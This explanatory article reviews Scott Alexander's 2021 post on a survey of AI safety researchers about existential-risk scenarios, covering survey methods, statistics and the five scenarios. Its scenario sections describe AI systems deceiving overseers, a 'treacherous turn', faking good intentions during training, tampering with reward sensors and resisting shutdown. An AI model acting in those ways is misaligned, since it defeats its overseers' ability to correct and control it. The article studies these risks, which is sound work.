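# Scott Alexander's "Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks" (2021) and the survey it reports

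## Earlier expert surveys and the five scenarios

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* is a short post that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2021. It reports a survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran the survey in August 2020 and published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021. Respondents to earlier surveys had estimated how likely an AI disaster was. This survey was mainly about what kind of disaster it would be, and respondents could choose among five risk scenarios (ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe) and "other".

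An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers some of the scenarios, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but never again control their civilisation's future. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it need not be malicious, or even malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

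Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked for conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing supposing that another is true: here, the chance that a given scenario was the cause, supposing that an AI-caused existential catastrophe has happened. Getting from there to a plain probability takes a multiplication:

P(scenario causes a catastrophe) = P(scenario was the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

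Someone who puts the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and gives war a conditional probability of 20% thinks there is a 2% chance of such a catastrophe through AI-related war. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% can give war the same 20%. The conditional answers therefore show how likely respondents think each scenario is relative to the others, but not how high they think the overall risk is.

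### Two earlier surveys

Alexander opens with two older surveys that did ask about the total risk from AI. He describes one correctly but makes a significant mistake about the other.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a questionnaire sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume such a machine would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

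| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
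| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

Alexander writes that Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people, but that is the number they invited, and 31% of them answered. He gives a probability of around 20% for people in "philosophy of AI or other very speculative fields", which is a good average of the conference groups, and around 7% for people in normal technical research, which is a good average of the other two groups.

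The labels are less reliable. Müller and Bostrom call the conference groups "theoretical", but they also note that the vast majority of people at the general-intelligence conferences do technical work. Those people stood out for believing that the field should go back to aiming at general intelligence, and someone who believes that has more reason than most to think about what happens if it succeeds. The overall 18% also depends heavily on the conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 answers, and Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted all of those conferences.

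Another problem is that the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. Those three did not expect human-level machines notably later than the other respondents did, but three people are too few to show much, and the comparison covered only the timing of advanced AI, not how badly it might turn out.

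Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a second, larger survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. They used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again spread their probability over five outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%.

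Alexander describes this as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". He again gives the number contacted as the number surveyed, and he also turns a probability into a share of people. His wording suggests that one expert in twenty expects catastrophe and the rest don't. Grace and colleagues found that the typical respondent saw about a one in twenty chance of something as bad as extinction, and half the respondents put the chance at that level or higher. Mild concern was therefore common across the field, rather than strong concern being limited to a few experts. Answers to another question in the survey also suggest that concern was widespread. When shown an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, 70% said that it identified a problem of at least moderate importance.

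The difference between the 18% or 7% and the 5% does not show that worry fell between 2013 and 2016. Müller and Bostrom reported means, which a few very high answers can raise substantially, while Grace and colleagues reported medians, which such answers barely move. The surveys also covered different populations and used different definitions.

Alexander warns that both surveys were open to response bias, since the least speculative-minded people might have thought the issue stupid and not replied. This is clearly true of Müller and Bostrom's survey, and Dreyfus is an example. It is less true of the 2016 survey, because Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their invitation email, so sceptics couldn't dismiss the topic before opening the questionnaire. Grace's team also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in background, although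 respondents were somewhat less cited and newer to the field. The non-respondents' opinions are unknown, so some bias may remain.

### How one story became several

Both questionnaires had a single category for disaster and no question about how it would happen. This omission mattered less around 2013 than it did later, because one scenario dominated discussion, in which a single AI suddenly outgrows human control. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had developed the best-known version of that scenario.

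By 2020, people had criticized the story and proposed alternatives. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett note that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and that most existed only as blog posts, which were less detailed than a book and had not been peer reviewed. They ran the survey because it was no longer clear which scenario experts believed in.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. In the older story, one system must leap ahead of everyone before they can react. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe and says that real failure will probably look different. He expects companies and governments to have spread AI widely through society before things go badly wrong, though he concedes that the faster progress is, the closer his expectations move to the stereotype.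 Other writers widened the list by giving weight to harm that people might do with AI that works as intended. They included Holden Karnofsky, explaining in 2016 why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy would make AI a priority, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the 2016 survey with Grace.

### Three scenarios that end in AI takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans make the most consequential decisions about the future. The superintelligence, easy-to-measure-goals and influence-seeking scenarios all end in an AI takeover, but they reach it in very different ways.

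In the superintelligence scenario, one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. A laboratory builds an AI that is about as good as people are at designing AI. That system helps build one that is better at this work, and each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. Müller and Bostrom call this loop by its standard name, an "intelligence explosion". Alexander also mentions a more mundane possibility: perhaps $10,000 worth of computing power buys roughly human intelligence and $50,000 buys something far beyond it. Either way, one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody can stop it or correct its goals if they are wrong.

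Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor. The most effective way to do that is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot, which the sponsor did not intend. An AI that is already strong enough goes ahead, but a weaker one may hide the idea, behave well until nobody can resist, and then act. Bostrom calls this switch a "treacherous turn". It is a problem for safety testing because a weak system would behave well whether it was safe or hiding such a plan.

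A good deal has to be true for this to happen. An argument map from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the premises:

- The system must have the means, physical as well as intellectual, to bring the world's resources under its control.
- Intelligence must be largely independent of final goals, so that a brilliant system can want something worthless or terrible. This is the orthogonality thesis.
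- Very different final goals must give a system reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and its own survival. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and it explains why an AI with no ill will towards anyone could still end up in conflict with everyone.

Much of the criticism of the scenario concerns its speed, which the earlier surveys also covered. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and 75% within thirty years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of a jump to vastly superhuman performance within two years was also 10%. The typical respondent in both groups therefore thought a very fast leap possible but unlikely. These are guesses from 2012 to 2016 by people with no record of forecasting such things,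 and they should be given little weight.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett later said that naming this scenario after Bostrom's book was probably a mistake, because he describes many other scenarios in it. They kept the label for the scenario most readers remember.

The easy-to-measure-goals scenario comes from Part I of Christiano's essay. Trial and error is a powerful way to achieve anything that can be measured over a short period. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but it has no similar way to measure whether it is helping him work out if he *should* vote for her. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and machine learning widens the gap between measurable goals and others, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for raising a number. The scenario involves no sudden leap in AI capability and no malicious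 actor.

Suppose, for example, that a city tells an AI system to lower reported crime. The system could prevent crimes, but making them harder to report would lower the same number with much less effort. In Alexander's version, a real-life Robocop makes reporting as difficult as possible, then deceives everyone involved so that they don't close the loophole. In Christiano's version, automated law enforcement ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures while citizens feel safer than they are. He also describes companies that deliver profits by manipulating consumers and capturing their regulators.

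For a while people notice such problems and patch them by choosing a better measure or banning a particular trick. As the systems grow more complicated, patching becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they automate that as well, and the automated patching also optimizes for something measurable. A country that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and many people really will be getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

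The scenario depends on AI remaining much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. That gap might close if AI could also help people reason about what they want and check whether they are getting it. The scenario also depends on competition strong enough to keep societies from stepping back. It is the easiest of the five to dispute as an existential catastrophe, because Carlier, Clarke and Schuett told their respondents that in it humans "permanently lose some influence over the future". Losing *some* influence is much less severe than extinction, and it is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is drastic.

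Part II of the essay, the source of the influence-seeking scenario, starts in the same world but ends far more violently. Many AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. The accident can happen because training searches through a huge number of possible ways for a system to think and keeps those that perform well. If the search finds a system that wants influence for its own sake and understands its situation, that system will also perform well, because performing well is how it gets put to use. Its scores will look the same as those of a system that simply wants what the engineers want. Testing for good intentions may make matters worse by rewarding the systems that are best at appearing well-intentioned.

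Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worries because a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal the engineers intended is a narrow target. He is reassured that training changes a system in small steps, and might instil roughly the right goals before the system is sophisticated enough to fake them. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking appears by default.

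After that the systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails visibly: an automated company runs off with the money, or a police system starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. People fix these failures, and if they fix the small ones well, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Dependence on automation grows until society could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has less reason to cooperate. The breakdown probably comes during some other emergency, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems malfunction and the disruption pushes others into conditions they never met in training. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order, their automated forces ignore it, and every attempt to respond depends on the same machines.

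The least developed part of the essay is why so many systems would turn against humans at once. The most influential systems would have the most to lose from a general collapse, and might prefer to police each other. A shared shock could change all their incentives at once without any conspiracy, but the essay doesn't show how large the shock must be, or what the machines must control before humans can no longer recover. The boundary with Part I is also unclear, as Christiano himself sees no clean line between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that never pursued it. To keep the categories separate, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett told respondents to count the easy-to-measure-goals scenario only if neither of the other takeovers also occurs.

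### Two scenarios that turn on human decisions

In the war and misuse scenarios, the AI may do exactly what its owners want. People cause the catastrophe, and AI gives them the means or the motive.

For the war scenario, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett referred respondents to Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that lists great-power war, possibly nuclear, among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Dafoe sees two main routes to such a war. In one, a state decides to fight now because it thinks AI gives a huge advantage to whoever strikes first, or because it expects a rival to get AI first and gain a lasting advantage. In the other, AI complicates a crisis and speeds up escalation until humans cannot manage it, and a war starts that no government wanted. Nuclear deterrence is a particular worry because it depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack.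 If AI helped one side find and destroy the other's weapons, both would have reason to strike early.

In Alexander's example, a country is about to gain a decisive military AI. Its rivals expect it to use this advantage before they can catch up, so they launch a pre-emptive strike. The rivals only have to believe that the AI will work; it doesn't have to be misaligned, or even finished.

Two conditions narrow the scenario. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett count a war only if no catastrophe would have occurred without developments in AI, and the damage has to be permanent. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Their wording also makes deliberate human action the immediate cause, which fits a pre-emptive strike better than the runaway escalation that Dafoe describes.

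In the misuse scenario, people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, but not in such a war. The source is Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which argues that AI could speed up the invention of other, enormously powerful technologies, which could then fall into the hands of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". A terrorist group might use AI to design a biological weapon that it could never have developed alone. A dictatorship might use it to predict and crush dissent so thoroughly that no opposition could ever form again. Dafoe writes that this kind of repression would require advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors everywhere.

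For this to happen, someone who wants to do it must obtain sufficiently powerful AI, and everyone else's defences must fail, although AI would presumably improve those too. The harm must again be permanent. A dictatorship could meet that condition without killing most people if nothing inside or outside it could ever bring it down.

Karnofsky distinguished misuse from what he called accident risks, where the AI itself pursues the wrong goal. His example of an accident is a system trained to maximise a numerical reward, which learns to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then to avoid being switched off. Better techniques for making AI pursue its makers' goals would help against that system, but they would do nothing against a dictator whose AI already obeys, and might strengthen the dictator's position. Karnofsky did not want misuse to dominate thinking about AI any more than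 it does for other powerful technologies, and he doubted that a globally catastrophic accident was very likely. He argued for working on both because so much was at stake.

The five scenarios don't cover every risk described in the sources they come from. A race between states, which Dafoe treats as a danger to peace, also tempts developers to skimp on safety, so it makes both war and takeover more likely. The last of his four risks, "value erosion from competition", doesn't clearly fit any of the five scenarios. Firms and states give up things they care about, one trade-off at a time, to keep up with rivals who have already done so. This resembles the easy-to-measure-goals scenario, but it can happen even if AI is perfectly obedient and no one means harm. A respondent who feared value erosion most in August 2020 would have had to put it under "other".

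## The August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett invited 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) answered. The two earlier surveys had response rates of 31% and 21%. On average, respondents gave "other" a higher probability than any of the five named scenarios.

Some of the invited researchers worked independently. The rest came from organisations including:

- groups known mainly for technical work, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Montreal laboratory Mila
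- groups working on policy or on global risks more broadly, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Partnership on AI
- the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy

People who think AI could never cause an existential catastrophe rarely take jobs at these places. Their absence would badly distort an estimate of the total risk, but it matters less here because respondents were asked to assume the catastrophe had happened and judge what caused it. The mix of specialists matters more, because someone who studies arms races has probably thought harder about war than someone who studies how AI systems learn to deceive. The averages therefore depend partly on how many of each the team invited. The published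 summary doesn't break the answers down by employer or speciality.

Respondents gave a conditional probability for each of the five scenarios and for "other scenarios". They chose each probability from a list instead of typing it in, because people reason poorly about very small probabilities. The team asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

The survey defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly. It counted any catastrophe that "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been ...", whether AI caused it directly or was a necessary contributing factor. The definition also covered a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

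### The results

| Option | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The means are higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high answers. The medians for separate scenarios also can't be added to get the median total. The medians for the three takeover scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent put 50% on the three together. This can happen when respondents concentrate their probability on different scenarios, so that each scenario gets mostly low answers but many respondents' totals are high.

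A preprint of the full paper gives more exact means of 16% for the superintelligence scenario, 16% for influence-seeking and 18% for easy-to-measure goals. By type, the averages are about 49% for AI takeover, 26% for war and misuse, and 25% for everything else.

These figures don't fit together perfectly. If war and misuse each had a mean of at least 15%, together they should come to about 30%, not 26%, and the six means should add up to more than 100%, even allowing for rounding. The one-hour rule is a likely reason. If each mean covers only the people who answered for that scenario, the six means come from different groups and needn't add up to 100%. The safest summary is that takeover got about half of the probability, war and misuse together got about a quarter, and "other" got about a quarter.

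Some respondents described in comments the scenarios they meant by "other". Most of those scenarios had no public write-up, and the rest were less developed than the five in the survey. At least a few were variations on the three takeover scenarios, so the true share for takeover was probably somewhat above 49%.

Respondents also rated their certainty, from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 ("completely certain, like probability estimates for a fair dice"). The median was 2, so a difference such as 16% versus 18% means very little.

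69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for Bostrom's superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett caution that these respondents may find a sudden leap in AI capability no less plausible than before, and may just have come to think other scenarios more likely to happen first.

Suppose, for example, that in 2015 a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe through superintelligence at 2% and the chance of any other AI catastrophe at 1%. The conditional probability of superintelligence, given some AI catastrophe, is then two thirds. By 2020 she has read Christiano and Dafoe, and she raises the chance of the others to 6%. The conditional probability of superintelligence falls to 2 in 8, or 25%, though she still thinks it as likely as before. Something like this probably explains part of the 69%, since most of the alternatives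 were new. The figure also depends on respondents accurately remembering what they used to think.

### Similar averages, different opinions

Very different sets of answers can produce the same averages, so the averages don't show that individual experts thought the five scenarios about equally likely. If all the respondents agreed and gave each of the six options one sixth, the mean for each option would be 16.7%. The means would be the same if the respondents disagreed completely, splitting evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option and giving 0% to the other five.

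The mean absolute deviation separates the two cases. It is the average distance between the individual answers and the mean answer. When everyone answers one sixth, it is zero. With six camps, one respondent in six is 83.3 percentage points above the mean, and the other five are 16.7 points below it:

(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 percentage points

| | Mean for each option | Mean absolute deviation |
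|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers one sixth | 16.7% | 0% |
| The actual survey | 15% to 25% | 9% to 18% |
| Six camps, each certain of one option | 16.7% | about 28% |

The real answers were therefore between a third and two thirds of the way from perfect agreement to complete polarisation. For the superintelligence scenario the deviation was 13%, about halfway. A quarter of respondents gave that scenario a probability of 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or higher.

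The gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 15 percentage points for superintelligence, and between 15 and 31 points across all the options. By that measure, respondents disagreed no more about superintelligence, the scenario people had argued about longest, than about any other option.

Most respondents also thought that some of the scenarios were unlikely:

| Probability given | To at least one scenario | To at least two | To at least three |
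|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 96% of respondents | 89% | 64% |
| 5% or less | 77% | 51% | not reported |

Seventy-seven percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, but they can't all have dismissed the same one. Every scenario had a median of at least 10%, so no more than about half of the people who rated any given scenario can have put it that low. Respondents therefore disagreed about which scenarios were unlikely.

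When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, Clarke replied in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that there were only weak correlations between some of the scenarios, but that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones.

### Overlapping scenarios and a broad definition

The exclusions in the easy-to-measure-goals and misuse scenarios prevent some double counting, but other overlaps remain. If a terrorist group deliberately builds an AI with hostile goals and the AI takes over the world, both the superintelligence and misuse scenarios fit. Two respondents who expect the same events could therefore record them under different scenarios.

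Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped, and Clarke later agreed. The team had struggled with this before launch, when they tested drafts on about ten people who thought aloud as they answered. One tester would suggest changing whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, the team would make the change, and the next tester would suggest reversing it. Schuett also acknowledged the overlap, and said people should treat the results only as "signposts" to the scenarios that respondents found most plausible.

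In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, matched the survey's scenarios to fields of research and calculated that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the hardest problems of AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Clarke doubted that the survey could support this comparison because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field corresponded to a single scenario. Riche replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across several fields, and that the overlap between the takeover scenarios and the two human-driven ones didn't seem huge.

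Riche has a point about the overlap, since much of it is probably among the takeover scenarios and disappears when they are grouped. Clarke's last objection is harder to answer. Better cooperation between states could make war less likely and reduce the pressure to deploy an unsafe system, so the percentage for war doesn't measure how useful work on cooperation would be.

A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed a different problem with the definition of a catastrophe. It seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that had never built advanced AI, if a well-behaved AI would have prevented the war. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The team replied that they had meant to include them but should have made this clear in the instructions. Schuett accepted the criticism, but guessed that most participants had never thought of the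 issue and that it had probably not distorted the results in a meaningful way. He conceded that Filan's comment suggested it was not irrelevant.

Another reader objected that the question combined the dangers of "too much" AI and "too little", which call for opposite remedies, so a respondent's answer could support either stopping AI research or funding more of it. The team replied that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that they wanted to learn what people thought would go wrong, not what to do about it. That is a fair defence of the survey's purpose, but it doesn't help with interpreting the "other" figure. The imagined war of 2050 would have to go under "other", because the war scenario requires that developments in AI made the catastrophe possible. Respondents who read the definition broadly therefore had a reason to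 give "other" a higher probability than those who read it narrowly, and nobody knows how many did so.

### What the team would have done differently

In October 2021 Clarke wrote about what the team had learned from running the survey. None of the three had experience with surveys, and Clarke thought this had probably caused more mistakes and trouble than it was worth.

The team did not preregister the survey, so they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Researchers who choose their tests after seeing the answers can unintentionally pick ones that favour their conclusions. Clarke mostly looked at the results and hoped that something interesting would emerge. The analysis took two rounds, and feedback on the first was that the conclusions were flawed. Clarke called this a reason to be somewhat more sceptical, but only of conclusions that go beyond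 reporting the estimates. It doesn't affect the medians and means. The claim of "considerable" disagreement is more open to question, because the team hadn't decided in advance how much would count as considerable. Still, the spread is wide enough that it's hard to think of a reasonable threshold it would fail.

Clarke's bigger regret was asking so many specific questions about vague concepts. Two respondents might have had different ideas of what a scenario involved, and the team would have averaged their answers without noticing. The team also wanted to know whether "general" or "specific" arguments had motivated people to work on AI risk, but some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, so the team couldn't draw clear conclusions.

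The survey had only two free-form questions, and several readers found the answers the most interesting part of the results. Clarke would have asked more of them, or considered interviews, which might have taken less time with such a small group. A survey researcher from the organisation Rethink Priorities replied that open questions tire respondents and have a similar weakness, since people answering in their own words may also be using different concepts. The researcher suggested running separate studies, for example interviews to find the right categories and then a questionnaire to count how many people hold each view.

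Outsiders had little chance to check any of this, because the team had promised participants that only its three members would see the raw answers, and in 2021 it published only a summary, with the full results available on request. Alexander mentions in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that the paper was not public, but he reports some figures for the overall risk that the summary leaves out.

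### Whether six options produce similar averages

The form of the question might have pushed the averages together. Someone who has little idea how to divide 100% among six options may start from equal shares and adjust too little. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) showed in five studies that people's probabilities leaned towards an equal split over whatever options the question listed. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. The AI survey's respondents were experts too, but they had low confidence in their answers, and they have no track record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

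A simple model helps to show what the bias could and couldn't do here. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat a stated probability as a weighted average of what the expert really believes, a pull from the way the question divides the possibilities, and a pull from answers to earlier questions. Leaving out the earlier answers, and assuming that the pull is towards equal shares of six options, gives:

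stated probability = (1 − w) × real belief + w × 1/6

Here w is the strength of the pull. If w is 0.3, someone who believes 5% will say 8.5%, and someone who believes 50% will say 40%.

An experiment in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives a rough idea of how large w might be. The experiment repeated parts of a 2003 study, with 603 American participants. One group gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but equal shares would be 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. The average answers were 32% and 27%. A difference of 36 points in the equal share therefore moved the answers by about 5 points, which makes w about 0.15.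 Answers to a question about a job applicant give a w of about 0.3, and answers to another weather question give nearly 0.5. A question about share prices showed no clear effect, and most of the effects were weaker than in the original study. The participants were members of the public responding to changes of wording, so the numbers are only a loose guide to how AI researchers would respond to a list of scenarios.

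The AI survey's results limit how large w can be. If w were 0.3, the lowest possible answer would be 5%, because a real belief of zero would be reported as 0.3 × 1/6. Since 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, w can be no more than 0.3 for those respondents under the model.

A pull of that size can't turn very different averages into similar ones. Real averages of 5% and 40% would show up as 8.5% and 33%, which are still far apart. If partition dependence affected the survey, respondents probably disagreed more than their answers suggest, because the pull draws everyone towards the same point. With w at 0.3, the deviation of 13% for the superintelligence scenario would correspond to a real one of almost 19%.

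The share for takeover is more vulnerable to how the options were divided. Three of the six options were takeovers, so a respondent who spread probability evenly would have put 50% on takeover without having any opinion about it. The mean was 49%. If the survey had offered a single takeover option alongside war, misuse and "other", the equal share for takeover would have been 25%, and with w at 0.3 the same respondents would have given takeover about 42%. Dividing war into nuclear and conventional war would also have lowered the figure for takeover.

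In other fields, changing the answer options can have effects this large. *Measuring inflation expectations* (Becker, Dürsch and Eife, 2026) reports two large experiments in which people assigned probabilities to ranges of future inflation. Changing the ranges but not the question could shift the average forecast, the uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents by several percentage points each. Giving half of a group of AI researchers one takeover option and the other half three would show how much of the 49% came from the list of options.

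## What Alexander concluded in 2021 and how well it holds

Alexander ended his post with three takeaways: people who work on aligning AI mostly put the risk of extinction at around 10%, their concerns had spread well beyond the superintelligence scenario, and they had no unified picture of what would go wrong. He was right about the lack of a unified picture and mostly right that concern had spread, but the 10% figure doesn't measure what he says it does.

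*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* begins with the two older surveys, then gives the new survey's figures for overall risk. Alexander then describes the scenarios, reports that none came out ahead, explains why this surprised him, and lists his takeaways. A podcast that reads his blog aloud released the post, unchanged, as an episode on 2 August 2021.

### The figures for overall risk

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Alexander reports a median of about 10%, about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it". Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

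These are the figures that the public summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, leaves out. A member of the team did post the medians in an online discussion in 2021, shortly before the summary came out, along with the means and the wording of the questions:

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
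| If longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

The overall mean was 23%, more than twice the median of 10%, though Alexander says that the means were "a bit higher than medians". If half the respondents gave 10% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 36% for the overall mean to be 23%. A large part of the group was therefore much more worried than the median respondent.

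His description of the 25% is also too broad. The question was about a world in which three overlapping communities stop working on the problem while governments, companies and other academics carry on as before. Many respondents belonged to those communities, so they were partly estimating how much good their own communities were doing. The 25% also has no 50-year limit, so it should be compared with the 10%, not with the 5% as Alexander's sentence seems to suggest.

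The team said in 2021 that it might publish the full results later. Nearly two years on, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, still quoted the summary and gave none of these figures in its list *AI Risk Surveys* (2023). The entry fairly describes the survey's aim as "not to estimate the probability of risks", but it doesn't mention that the team had asked for such estimates.

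Alexander also noticed that respondents leaned slightly towards the risks in their own field. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, and people in tech worried more about technical failures. He found the graphs hard to read and guessed that the difference was something like 10% versus 15%. If the 75 respondents split evenly into two groups, and their answers varied as much as they did for the superintelligence scenario, chance alone would typically separate the two averages by three points or more. A five-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The lean is still plausible, since people tend to work on what worries them.

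### Where his retelling departs from the survey

Alexander's versions of the scenarios are livelier than the descriptions the respondents saw, and some of them cover different ground.

- **Superintelligence.** Respondents read about a single AI system, hostile to humanity, that becomes capable of complete world domination. Alexander allows "one (or a few)" such systems, and has them act unpredictably on untested goals. He stops before the takeover.
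- **Influence-seeking.** The survey's version needs multiple AIs. Alexander adds that one very important AI might be enough, such as one that controls nuclear weapons.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** He calls this "Goodharting ourselves to death", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the survey's version nobody has to die.
- **Misuse.** The survey's description is one general sentence about intentional misuse. Alexander fills it in with terrorists, a dictatorship that crushes dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent feudal oligarchy.

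The dictatorship is a fair reading of misuse, because the survey referred respondents to Karnofsky, who had written about authoritarians. The oligarchy fits less well, because billionaires who use AI to make more money are using it for its ordinary purpose. Some respondents would probably have put that outcome under "other", or under easy-to-measure goals if the companies' AIs were pursuing profit at everyone else's expense.

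Alexander's versions of the scenarios affect what his readers think the numbers measure, though not the numbers themselves, since the respondents never saw his versions. Someone who learns that experts gave a decent share of the probability to "Goodharting ourselves to death" will reasonably assume that the scenario involves people dying.

### Whether researchers put extinction from misaligned AI at 10%

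Alexander's first takeaway is that people in the field "mostly assign 'low' probability (~10%) that unaligned AI will result in human extinction". He based this on the survey's question about overall risk, but the answers to that question cover much more than extinction from misaligned AI. They include war, misuse, and futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had. One reader objected that Alexander had confused conditional probabilities with unconditional ones, until they found the separate question about overall risk in the questionnaire.

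A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. The three takeover scenarios got about half of the conditional probability:

10% × 0.5 = 5%

That figure is still for takeover, which people can survive, as they do in the easy-to-measure-goals scenario. Excluding that scenario leaves the other two takeover scenarios with about 32% of the conditional probability, which lowers the result to about 3%. Even the 3% includes outcomes other than extinction, because the survey's description of the influence-seeking scenario also covers humans who live on with no influence at all.

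These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Multiplying one group average by another gives the right answer only if people who are more worried overall divide up their worry in the same way as everyone else. Suppose there are just two respondents:

| | Overall risk | Share for takeover | Risk from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Respondent B | 40% | 80% | 32% |
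| Average | 21% | 50% | 16.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 10.5%, well short of the true 16.2%. Something similar may have happened in the survey, since a person who thinks AI takeover is likely has reason to give a high overall figure. Starting from the mean of 23% instead of the median also makes a big difference, giving about 11% for takeover. So 10% might not be far off as an average for misaligned AI, but the survey's median doesn't show that, let alone a 10% average for extinction.

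### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

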